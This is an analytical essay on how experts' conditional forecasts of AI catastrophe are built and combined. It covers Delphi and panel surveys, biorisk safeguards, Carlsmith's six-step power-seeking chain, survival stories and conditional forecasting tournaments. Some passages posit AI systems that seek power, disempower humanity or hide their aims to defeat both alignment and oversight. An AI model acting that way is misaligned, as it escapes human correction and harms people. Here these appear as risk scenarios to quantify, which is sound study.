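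| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 1.8 |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 1.6 |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 1.9 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 2.4 |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI systems can do, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Under business as usual, the probability was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 categories. Under pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% in five, including environmental harm and the combined category of inequality and unemployment, and was at least 5% in all 24.

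Mitigations roughly halved the estimated probability of the worst outcome for these risks, but expected severity fell by only 0.36 to 0.53 points on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The most severe risks started at about 3.5. If the experts had been asked only about the typical outcome, they would have seemed to think that mitigation helps modestly.

The wording made a fall in the estimates almost certain, since few experts would say that cost-effective efforts to reduce a risk do nothing. The size of the fall is more informative but hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short because they feared that a precise figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor the answers to a number whose practical meaning even specialists couldn't judge. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policy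 packages.

Suppose one expert assumes voluntary testing and puts the risk at 18%, while another assumes compulsory licensing and puts it at 6%. The two may agree completely about what each policy would achieve, or they may disagree even more than the figures suggest. Their mean, 12%, is neither expert's estimate for either policy, so an official can't use it to choose between testing and licensing.

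"Business as usual" is also open to interpretation. When the first round began, the European Union had already passed its AI Act, but some enforcement powers were not due to take effect until August 2026. Experts could have differed on whether to count those powers as existing practice or as an additional mitigation.

Neither column is a marginal estimate. Saeri and colleagues didn't assign probabilities to the two scenarios, so we can't calculate a weighted average. The scenarios also don't cover every possibility. Companies might abandon safeguards they already have, which would be worse than business as usual, or governments might impose a moratorium, which would go well beyond pragmatic, cost-effective mitigation. An expert's marginal estimate for dangerous capabilities could therefore be higher than their figure for business as usual or lower than their figure for mitigation. Peter Slattery,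 one of the researchers, told the University of Queensland (2026) that competition gives laboratories and governments limited incentives to slow down or invest enough in safety, which is a reason to take business as usual seriously as a forecast but doesn't establish how likely it is.

The experts' estimates mostly fell furthest for risks that started with a high probability, and an estimate of 20% has more room to fall than one of 8%. The experts may also have believed that mitigation works better on those risks, but the study's design can't separate the two explanations. The experts also didn't rate the effectiveness of particular measures, so the results don't show which risks are easiest to reduce.

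Combining the categories into an overall risk would also be a mistake. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The study warns against that inference. The experts didn't estimate the joint probability, the catastrophes are probably correlated, and some categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

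### What happened to the condition in the press

News reports tended to omit the phrase "business as usual", at least in their openings. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with an unconditional one-in-five chance of AI "gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm". Further down, it introduces the five leading risks as those that apply "if companies and organizations stay on the current course", which is a fair paraphrase of the condition. The article then reports that the chances remained above 10% with mitigations. This is wrong for one of the five risks, competitive dynamics, which fell to 7%.

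International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and the same five percentages without the condition. Its headline, "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities", turns the experts' average probability into a proportion of experts. A mean of about 20% could come from every expert giving 20%, or from a fifth giving 100% and the rest giving 0%. The headline also changes the event, because the 21.5% is the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities, not the chance that AI develops them. In the trade press, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* opens with a "very real risk" of catastrophe within five years, again without the condition.

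The study's abstract limits the finding about 18 of the 24 risks to business as usual, but its conclusion omits that condition, as journalists did. Professional forecasters can be careless with other people's numbers too. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts its experts' 0.3% by 2030 with a 25% chance of "human extinction" within the next few decades, which it attributes to Amodei, though he specified neither extinction nor a date.

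### A biological capability, with and without safeguards

The panel varied the pace of AI without specifying policy, and the Delphi study did the reverse. A 2025 study of biological risk varied each in turn. In that study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that humans cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.

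The participants first gave a baseline estimate with no condition. They then considered thirteen capabilities that LLMs might acquire, such as particular results on biology tests by early 2026. They also estimated the risk, with and without safeguards, assuming that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus.

| What the experts assumed | Median annual risk in 2028 |
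|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same influenza capability, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

Under one safeguard, AI companies would have to keep their leading models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking, meaning tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The other would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. The influenza capability adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline, and the two safeguards together remove 0.85 points of that increase, or about nine-tenths.

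This answers a narrower question than the Delphi study did. The safeguards are specific enough for two experts to picture roughly the same thing, and the capability stays fixed while they change. Otherwise, some experts might have assumed weaker AI and some stronger, and the estimates would have mixed the effect of the safeguards with the effect of the capability. That precision also makes the 0.4% less general, because it is conditional on both the safeguards and the capability. It isn't an estimate of the risk given only that governments pass a screening law, because AI companies might not also secure their models and the AI of 2028 might not have exactly that capability.

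One of the conditions had already come true. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top team on the virology test until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

The experts' figures show how unlikely they must have thought this. Take someone whose estimates equal the medians, and write B for the test result by the date in the question. The law of total probability gives

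0.3% = 1.5% × P(B) + P(C | not B) × (1 − P(B)).

The risk without B can't be negative, so P(B) can't be more than 0.3/1.5, or 20%. If the expert put the risk without B at 0.2%, P(B) would be about 8%. On learning that B was true, this expert should move from 0.3% towards 1.5%.

The result might not move the experts all the way to their estimate conditional on B. They would have learned more than B, including how early an AI passed the test and perhaps something about that model's safeguards. They might also reasonably conclude that the test was a worse guide to dangerous ability than they had thought. But their 0.3% baseline would still be out of date, because it is an average that gave most of its weight to a world without this capability.

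### Different effects, and different events

The table puts the main comparisons side by side.

| Study and change of condition | Event | Period | Estimates | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel: slow to rapid progress | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people | To 2030 | 0.08% to 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 points |
| The same | The same | To 2100 | 2% to 10% | 5 | 8 points |
| Delphi study: mitigations to business as usual | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or equivalent, from dangerous capabilities | 5 years to September 2030 | 12% to 21.5% | 1.8 | 9.5 points |
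| Biological risk: baseline to virology capability | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 only | 0.3% to 1.5% | 5 | 1.2 points |
| Biological risk: influenza capability, with safeguards to without | The same | 2028 only | 0.4% to 1.25% | 3.1 | 0.85 points |

Fixing a condition moved experts' estimates by a factor of about two in the Delphi study and of three to twelve in the other two. These are large effects for the same people considering the same event, but they don't show that the pace of AI matters more than mitigation. The ratio is smallest where the gap in percentage points is largest, partly because low probabilities have more room to multiply. A probability of 0.08% can rise twelvefold and stay below 1%, while one of 12% can rise only about eightfold before it reaches 100%.

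The size of an effect also depends on how far apart the conditions are. Slow and rapid progress lie near opposite ends of what the panel considered, whereas the baseline in the biological study already included some chance of the capability. The two fivefold ratios therefore measure different things, and the biological figure is more comparable to the panel's rise of 2 to 3.3 times over its estimate with no scenario. A milder condition has a smaller effect. In forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from four leading AI models in September 2026, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 on the assumption that the best score on a general index of AI capability in six months' time would be at the 75th percentile of the models' own forecasts.

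The probabilities themselves are even harder to compare than the ratios. Under business as usual, the Delphi experts gave 21.5% to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by September 2030, while the panel gave 1% to any AI-related catastrophe by 2030, even if progress was rapid. But the panel's event requires about 800 times as many deaths, and financial losses don't count toward it. Saeri and colleagues make the same point about earlier forecasting tournaments, which used the 10% threshold and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

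The panel's estimates depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. With no scenario specified, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and a 2% chance that it would cause the death of a tenth of humanity. This 31-fold difference is much larger than the difference between slow and rapid progress for either horizon after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a one in four chance of the smaller event by 2031. If that figure is conditional on the event happening by 2050, as its figure for 2035 is, the unconditional probability is about 16%. Both 25% and 16% are close to the Delphi study's 21.5%, so the two groups of experts may disagree much less than the headline figures suggest.

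Some disagreement probably remains. The Delphi experts had no record as forecasters, people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and each expert rated only their own specialities. The study also reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the other two report medians. The estimates also cover different periods. A 1.5% annual risk would add up to 14% over ten years if it stayed the same and the years were independent, compared with the estimate of 10% by 2100. But the experts gave the 1.5% for 2028 alone, and the ten-year figure also assumes that nobody introduces better safeguards in the meantime.

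## How are conditional estimates averaged into a marginal one?

The panel's experts gave one estimate of catastrophe for slow AI progress and another for rapid progress. Combining the two into a marginal estimate with the law of total probability requires first judging how likely each scenario is. Other forecasters instead list the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. Both methods are sound, but with either it is easy to make mistakes that change the answer several-fold.

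### Weighting the scenarios

In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median estimate of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 was 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. If w is the weight on rapid progress and slow progress gets the rest, the marginal estimate in per cent is

10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w.

A weight of 0.1 gives 2.8%, and a weight of 0.5 gives 6%. Two people who accept both of the panel's conditional estimates can therefore differ by a factor of two in their marginal estimates solely because they disagree about the pace of AI.

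The formula leaves out everything between slow and rapid progress, including the panel's own moderate scenario. If the weights are 28% for slow progress, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid, and moderate progress carries a 4% risk (an invented figure), the marginal estimate is 0.56% + 1.96% + 2.30%, or about 4.8%. Counting moderate progress as slow, with a 2% risk, lowers the estimate to 3.8%. Omitting the moderate scenario lowers it to 2.9%, because this is equivalent to assigning zero risk to the most likely scenario. Checking that the weights add up to 100% catches this omission.

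The formula can also be solved for the weight on rapid progress. Given the slow and rapid medians for the same dates, the experts' medians with no scenario (0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100) imply weights of 24%, 25% and 37.5%. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so a consistent forecaster would use one weight for all three dates. Perhaps the experts think that moderate progress becomes nearly as dangerous as rapid progress in the long run. Rounding could also explain the difference, since a median of 4% for 2100 would have implied a weight of 25%.

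### Where the weights come from

A weight of 24% is very close to the 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 that the organisers, in 2025, reported as the average expert's estimate. But they had asked what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was.

The 23% is therefore an expected share of the vote, which can be very different from a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote, for example, may be almost certain to win the election. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%, and so would an expert who sees a 23% chance that everybody chooses it and a 77% chance that nobody does. Only the second expert thinks that most of the panel might choose it. The expected share equals the probability only if the panel is certain to be unanimous.

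The wording "best match" causes a smaller problem. AI in 2030 could resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two and still fall well short of its description. The 10% estimate of catastrophe is conditional on that description, so it may be too high for some of the futures included in the 23%.

Readers pointed out both problems, and in November 2025 the institute reworded its report. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The 28% for slow progress and the remaining half or so for moderate progress are also expected vote shares. People can still use these shares as rough weights, but only if they assume that the panel will largely agree in 2030 about what happened.

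In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a question about AGI that avoids the problem. The question also depends on a vote, but respondents estimate how likely a majority is, and a majority either happens or doesn't. The Institute also asked in that wave when the rapid scenario would arrive, and the answers are a better basis for a weight than a vote share.

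Any weight from 2025 may also be out of date. Experts who answered both the first and eighth waves raised their mean forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 means a technology as important as electricity. The rise is small and concerns 2040 rather than 2030, but it suggests the experts would now give rapid progress somewhat more weight.

### Why the medians don't combine

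Even perfect weights would not make 2 + 8w the panel's marginal estimate, because the 2% and the 10% are medians. Take three invented experts:

| | Risk if progress is slow | Risk if progress is rapid | Weight on rapid | Marginal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 5% | 0.9 | 4.6% |
| Expert B | 2% | 50% | 0.1 | 6.8% |
| Expert C | 10% | 20% | 0.2 | 12% |
| Median | 2% | 20% | 0.2 | 6.8% |

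The median of the experts' marginal estimates is 6.8%. Combining the medians of the other three columns gives 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2%, or 5.6%. The 2% comes from expert B and the other two figures from expert C, so no single expert gave all three of the estimates used to calculate 5.6%.

Using means is even worse in this example. The mean risks are 4.3% and 25% and the mean weight is 0.4, which together give 12.6%, higher than any of the three experts' own estimates. Expert B thinks rapid progress would be very dangerous but is unlikely, and expert A thinks it is likely but not very dangerous. Using the means combines B's high estimate of the danger with A's high estimate of the likelihood.

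If all three experts used the same weight, the means would combine correctly, but the medians still wouldn't. With a weight of 0.2 for everyone, the marginal estimates are 1.8%, 11.6% and 12%. Their median is 11.6%, but combining the separate medians still gives 5.6%, about half as much.

The remedy is to calculate each person's marginal estimate first and then take the median. This requires the individual answers, which published summaries rarely include. The institute used this order to calculate AI's share of the total risk. It asked the experts directly for the marginal risk, and their answer of 5% is a better guide to their beliefs than any figure an outsider can calculate from the scenario medians.

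### Multiplying a chain of steps

The best-known chain of conditional probabilities is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he made public in April 2021. The chain concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy, and that make plans with an accurate understanding of what gaining power would involve. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

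| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
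| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. It is a marginal estimate because the chain includes the probability of every condition it relies on. Dropping the first step would leave a conditional estimate of 7.9%, the risk if people can build such systems by 2070.

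A chain of conditional probabilities is a weighted sum in which all but one of the terms are zero. In his 2021 estimate, Carlsmith first divides the future into a 65% branch where such systems are feasible and a 35% branch where they aren't, and he counts no risk in the second. Each later step splits off another branch in the same way. The 95% chance of avoiding this catastrophe therefore has six parts. The largest are 35 points for the systems not being feasible and 31 points for aligned systems not being much harder to build than misaligned ones. Together, these two make up 70% of the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

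In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate above 10%. He gave no new figures for the steps, so readers can't tell what changed. Raising both of the 40% steps to 57% would double the result, but so would many other combinations. The original estimate was already unstable. When Carlsmith entered low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

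Others have put their own numbers into Carlsmith's chain or a similar one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% before looking at Carlsmith's figures, then raised it to about 4% because he thought he had underestimated the fourth step. Nate Soares shortened the chain to three steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and got about 77%. Soares and Carlsmith differ much less over whether such systems will be feasible (85% against 65%) than over the risk if they are (about 90% against 8%).

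### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity might come through. They describe four:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

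If any one of these four works, humanity survives. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each has an even chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Someone who gives each route a 90% chance of working puts the probability of destruction at 0.01%, while someone who gives each a 10% chance puts it at 65.6%. These probabilities of destruction differ 6,561-fold, but the corresponding chances of survival, 99.99% and 34.4%, differ only about threefold. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe the 6,561-fold difference as a disagreement about the chance of survival.

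Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist's figures are unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. Suppose someone sees an 80% chance that one of the first two routes prevents extremely powerful AI, leaving a 20% chance that it emerges. To keep the total risk at or below 5%, this person must also believe that alignment or oversight would work at least 75% of the time, since 0.20 × 0.25 is 0.05. Cappelen and colleagues consider this combination of beliefs demanding because they argue that each route faces serious obstacles.

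However, their 5% measures something different from Carlsmith's estimate. They look a few thousand years ahead instead of stopping at 2070, and they count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as well as extinction. A scientific barrier or a ban therefore has to hold for much longer to count as a success.

### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that such calculations can commit what he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps lowers the product. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% will get at most 26% from six steps and 11% from ten, whatever the subject.

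The usual reply is that each step is already conditional on the earlier ones. Carlsmith's fifth step, for example, is a 40% chance that humanity loses power given that misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. A reader who thinks 40% is too low under that condition can raise it, and multiplying the steps is still correct.

This reply deals with the mathematics but not the psychology. Carlsmith accepts that people may struggle to imagine having learned that the earlier steps are true, and may then treat the steps as less closely connected than they are. As a check, he recast the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also tried versions framed around things going well. He doubted that these checks removed much of the bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. But he points out that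 a single direct forecast can hide how many things have to happen for it to come true.

One survey provides a little evidence on the size of the bias. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Respondents estimated the probability of each step in a six-step chain similar to Carlsmith's, and also estimated the overall risk directly. The average estimates for the steps multiply to 18.7%, while the average direct estimate was 23.2%. Among the 14 respondents who considered themselves experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The products are lower by a fifth to a quarter, as expected if the objection is right, but a bias of that size couldn't explain the difference between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. The sample is small, though, and people who answer both questions in one survey may adjust one answer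 to fit the other.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that Carlsmith frames the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when it would be better to ask how humanity could reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Soares similarly thinks that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. The choice of framing can greatly change the estimate of anyone who gives cautious, middling answers. Four steps at 80% each multiply to 41%, which is the risk if the steps are required for catastrophe. If they are required for safety, 41% is the chance of safety and the risk is 59%.

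Each framing fits only part of the problem. Catastrophe can require several things to go wrong, such as an AI gaining power and nobody being able to take it back. Avoiding it can also require several things to go right, for example if every developer has to be careful. Calculating the probability both ways is a useful test, since a forecaster who gets 10% one way and 50% the other doesn't yet have a stable estimate.

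### Missing branches and connected steps

Carlsmith describes the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps failed. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. The branch where the systems are feasible but the incentives are weak has a probability of 0.65 × 0.20, or 13%. If the risk in that branch were 5%, it would add 0.65 percentage points to the total. Carlsmith guesses that all such omissions together would add a percentage point or two. He also deliberately excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI that works as intended, so the 5% product should not be used as an estimate of the total risk from AI.

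Omitting a survival story has the opposite effect, because a fifth way to survive would lower the probability of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues mention several candidates, including a lasting stalemate between rival misaligned AIs, and suggest that readers could add a category for other stories. If a fifth route had a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed, the probability of destruction would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

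Another common mistake is to multiply probabilities that don't take the earlier steps into account. Suppose alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of failing when considered separately. If the two failures were unrelated, both would happen 25% of the time. But an AI that is good at hiding its aims could defeat both, so oversight might fail in 90% of the cases where alignment has already failed. Both would then fail 45% of the time. With all four survival stories, if the first has a 50% chance of failing and each of the others has an 80% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 25.6%. That is about four times the 6.25% that results from using 50% for every failure.

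Carlsmith gives the alignment step a probability of 40% if there are strong incentives to build the systems, but 35% averaged over strong and weak incentives. The average is lower because weak incentives would make a dubious system less attractive to deploy. He puts the probability of strong incentives at 80%, so the two figures agree only if the alignment step has a probability of 15% without strong incentives. A reader who multiplied 65%, 80% and 35%, mistaking the average for the conditional figure, would underestimate the product of the three steps by an eighth.

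The first step probably affects the later ones too. Someone who is now certain that such systems are feasible could replace the 65% with 100% and get 7.9%. But they would also have learned that the systems came decades before 2070. Carlsmith argues that faster progress leaves less time to learn from alignment failures and correct them, so the probabilities of the later steps should also rise.

### "Dissolving" the risk

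In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 1.6%, whereas multiplying the survey's average answers gives 18.7%. Both estimates are conditional on somebody inventing AGI, because the survey questions assumed it.

To get the lower figure, Bates simulated 5,000 chains. For each chain, the simulation drew one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. A single low answer makes the product small, and high answers can't offset it because no step can exceed 100%. Just over half of the simulated chains gave a risk below 3%, while about one in twenty gave 50% or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is very low, but that if we don't, the risk is much higher than the average suggests.

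Critics objected to Bates's use of the geometric mean of the odds to get the 1.6%. Calculating this mean exactly requires multiplying the odds from all 5,000 simulations together and taking the 5,000th root. Bates's computer couldn't do that, so Bates used a close approximation. Some forecasters recommend the geometric mean for combining several people's estimates of the same event. But Bates presents the simulations as worlds we might live in, and by the law of total probability, the overall risk across such worlds is the ordinary mean of their probabilities, weighted by how likely each world is. If the risk is 1% in half of the possible worlds and 49% in the other half, the overall risk is 25%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. The ordinary mean of Bates's simulations is 9.6%.

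Another objection is that the simulation mixes answers from different people. If an optimist gives each of the six steps 10% and a pessimist gives each 99%, their products are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation draws each step from either person at random, the mean product is only 2.6%, because most chains include at least one of the optimist's answers. But the pessimist's six answers presumably reflect a single view of how hard AI is to control. If that view is right about one step, it is more likely to be right about the others.

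In response to the critics, Bates also multiplied each respondent's own answers, which keeps each person's view intact. The four results come from the same survey:

| | Geometric mean of the odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each step from a random respondent | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| All steps from the same respondent | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The bottom right figure is the appropriate one for a marginal probability over different people's views of the world, and it is close to the original 18.7%. The low headline estimate results mostly from the averaging method.

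Bates's point about the split holds up better. Bates compares the situation to a house with a 10% risk of fire each year. If one local electrician's work carries a 50% risk and everyone else's carries 1%, the owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to replace it. Until then, 10% is still the right probability, even though the risk given who did the wiring is either 50% or 1%. However, Bates's simulated chains are combinations of survey answers, so they don't show that the world is divided in this way or how to find out which kind of world we live in. The survey does suggest where to look, because the self-described experts differed most from the respondents as a whole over whether an AI that had already gained some power would go on to disempower humanity. The experts put the probability at 76%, compared with 57% for the whole sample.

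## How do forecasting tournaments ask conditional questions, and how well does it work?

Forecasting tournaments reward people for accuracy, which most expert surveys don't. Accuracy is easy to score on an ordinary question, because every forecast is compared with the same result. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met, so organisers have to decide what to do when it isn't.

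### Conditional pairs

The online forecasting platform Metaculus added conditional questions in February 2023 and explained the format in *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023). A pair links two yes-or-no questions, a "parent" (the condition) and a "child" (the outcome). Forecasters estimate the probability of the child twice, once assuming that the parent happens and once assuming that it doesn't. In one early pair, the parent was whether Bing would have more than 5% of the search engine market in March 2024. The child was whether the market value of Alphabet, which owns Google, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave a 56% chance of the fall if Bing passed 5%, and 44% if it didn't.

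Once the answer to the parent question is known, Metaculus scores only the matching branch and cancels the other. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If Bing stayed below 5% and Alphabet's value fell, the 44% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.56², or about 0.31. The 56% forecast would have no score, and nobody would find out whether it was good.

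Forecasters have no reason to lie just because a branch may be cancelled. A forecaster's expected score on a branch is the chance that the branch occurs times her expected score if it does. Her answer doesn't affect that chance, so her best answer is still her honest conditional probability, however unlikely the condition.

If a conditional forecast is scored only when its condition occurs, forecasters have less incentive to research unlikely conditions. Suppose a condition is 5% likely, and an hour of research would improve a forecaster's Brier score by 0.02 on whichever branch she studies, the one where the condition occurs or the one where it doesn't. The expected gain is 0.001 on the first branch and 0.019 on the second. If she wants to win, she will spend the hour on the second branch or on a different question. But policymakers may care most about an unlikely condition, such as an international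 moratorium on AI development.

Conditional questions also sharply reduce the number of forecasts that can be scored. Metaculus posted one new conditional question a week in its *Conditional Cup*, which ran from October 2023 to December 2024, for a total of about 60. Someone who answered both branches of each question would have made about 120 forecasts, of which Metaculus could score at most 60. If the less likely condition in each pair had a 10% chance on average, only about six scored forecasts would be for that condition, far too few to judge anyone's skill at forecasting under unlikely conditions.

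*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes conditions that people can later observe from counterfactual ones, and notes that the forecast itself can affect which are which. For example, if forecasters announce that AI is very dangerous without regulation, and governments respond by regulating it, no one can observe what would have happened without regulation, so the forecast can't be tested.

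### Scoring forecasts of distant catastrophes

A single outcome is weak evidence about a small probability, even when the condition is met. In the 2025 study of biological risk, experts put the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. A year without an epidemic would barely help distinguish between those estimates. Even at 1.5%, we would expect only one epidemic in about 67 comparable cases. Extinction by 2100 is an even harder case, since forecasters who rule it out must wait most of a lifetime for their reward and those who predict it correctly won't be alive to receive one.

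One substitute is reciprocal scoring, which the organisers of the 2022 tournament used for long-run questions. They asked each forecaster to predict the median forecast of another skilled group and rewarded the predictions that came closest. Organisers can pay out as soon as the other group has answered. They can also score both branches of a conditional question, because the other group can estimate both.

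Reciprocal scoring assumes that the group whose answer forecasters must predict is trying hard to find the truth, so their best strategy is to work out the truth themselves. That assumption can fail. A forecaster who has good evidence for a 10% risk but expects the other group to answer 2% scores best by answering 2%. If both groups make the same mistake, neither group's score suffers. Reciprocal scoring can get people to take a question seriously, but a good score isn't evidence that they are right about the catastrophe.

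### Conditional trees

Another approach is to look for conditions that resolve soon and would change people's estimates of the distant catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this between May 2022 and October 2023. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

An interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and that would raise their estimate a lot. They chose the best one and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. The interviewer usually repeated the exercise for two later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, so that the events formed a path of increasingly strong warning signs. The researchers call the resulting diagram a conditional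 tree, because the path branches wherever an event may or may not happen.

The interviewees only had to sketch the events, and a separate team turned the sketches into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. For example, one expert worried that AI might prevent people from controlling important parts of their lives. The team's version included AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for a year or more.

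To rank the questions, the researchers calculated each one's "value of information", the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty about extinction. It depends both on how far the answer would move the forecaster's estimate and on how likely each answer is. If p is the probability of the catastrophe, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

measured in bits. It is zero when the forecaster is certain either way, and reaches its maximum of one bit when p is 50%.

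*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives an illustrative case. A forecaster puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 25%, and an indicator has a 20% chance of happening. The forecaster would lower the risk to 6.2% if the indicator happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't. The table shows the uncertainty calculation.

| | Chance | Risk of catastrophe | Uncertainty |
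|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | | 25% | 0.811 bits |
| The indicator happens | 20% | 6.2% | 0.335 bits |
| The indicator doesn't happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.878 bits |
| Average over both answers | | 25% | 0.769 bits |

The value of information is 0.811 − 0.769, or 0.042 bits. An oracle who told the forecaster whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.811 bits of uncertainty, so the indicator provides about 5% as much information as the oracle. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 3% and would still do so after a deadly cyberattack. A question about cyberattacks has no value for that person's forecast, however important cyberattacks are in themselves.

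McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms, using ratings from up to eight superforecasters. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. The difference for later questions was elevenfold but not statistically significant.

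The comparison gave the interviews an advantage, though. The researchers picked the platform questions for their popularity, and users may like a question about AI-made films without thinking it bears on extinction. They had also screened their own questions in a quick first round, partly by how informative the same eight superforecasters found them. The result shows that popular questions are poor warning signs, but it probably exaggerates how much better an average interview would do.

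One unusual answer also had a large effect. The top question for 2030, about AI locking people out, scored an average of 3.55% of the maximum. One superforecaster thought this was only 0.5% likely but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question scored 25% of the maximum for that person and averaged about 0.5% for the other seven. Going by the published averages, leaving out this answer would reduce the interview questions' advantage to a factor of six or seven.

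Experts and superforecasters sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same condition. One question asked whether, by 2070, there would still be no AI system that both had AGI-like abilities and did well on measures of alignment. The experts found this question the most informative of all, and a "yes" raised their estimate of the risk by half on average. It lowered the superforecasters' estimate by a fifth, perhaps because they took it as a sign that nobody had built AGI. The answer would be "yes" either if nobody had built AGI or if every AGI were misaligned, so each group had to decide which was more likely. Asking about the two cases separately would have avoided the problem.

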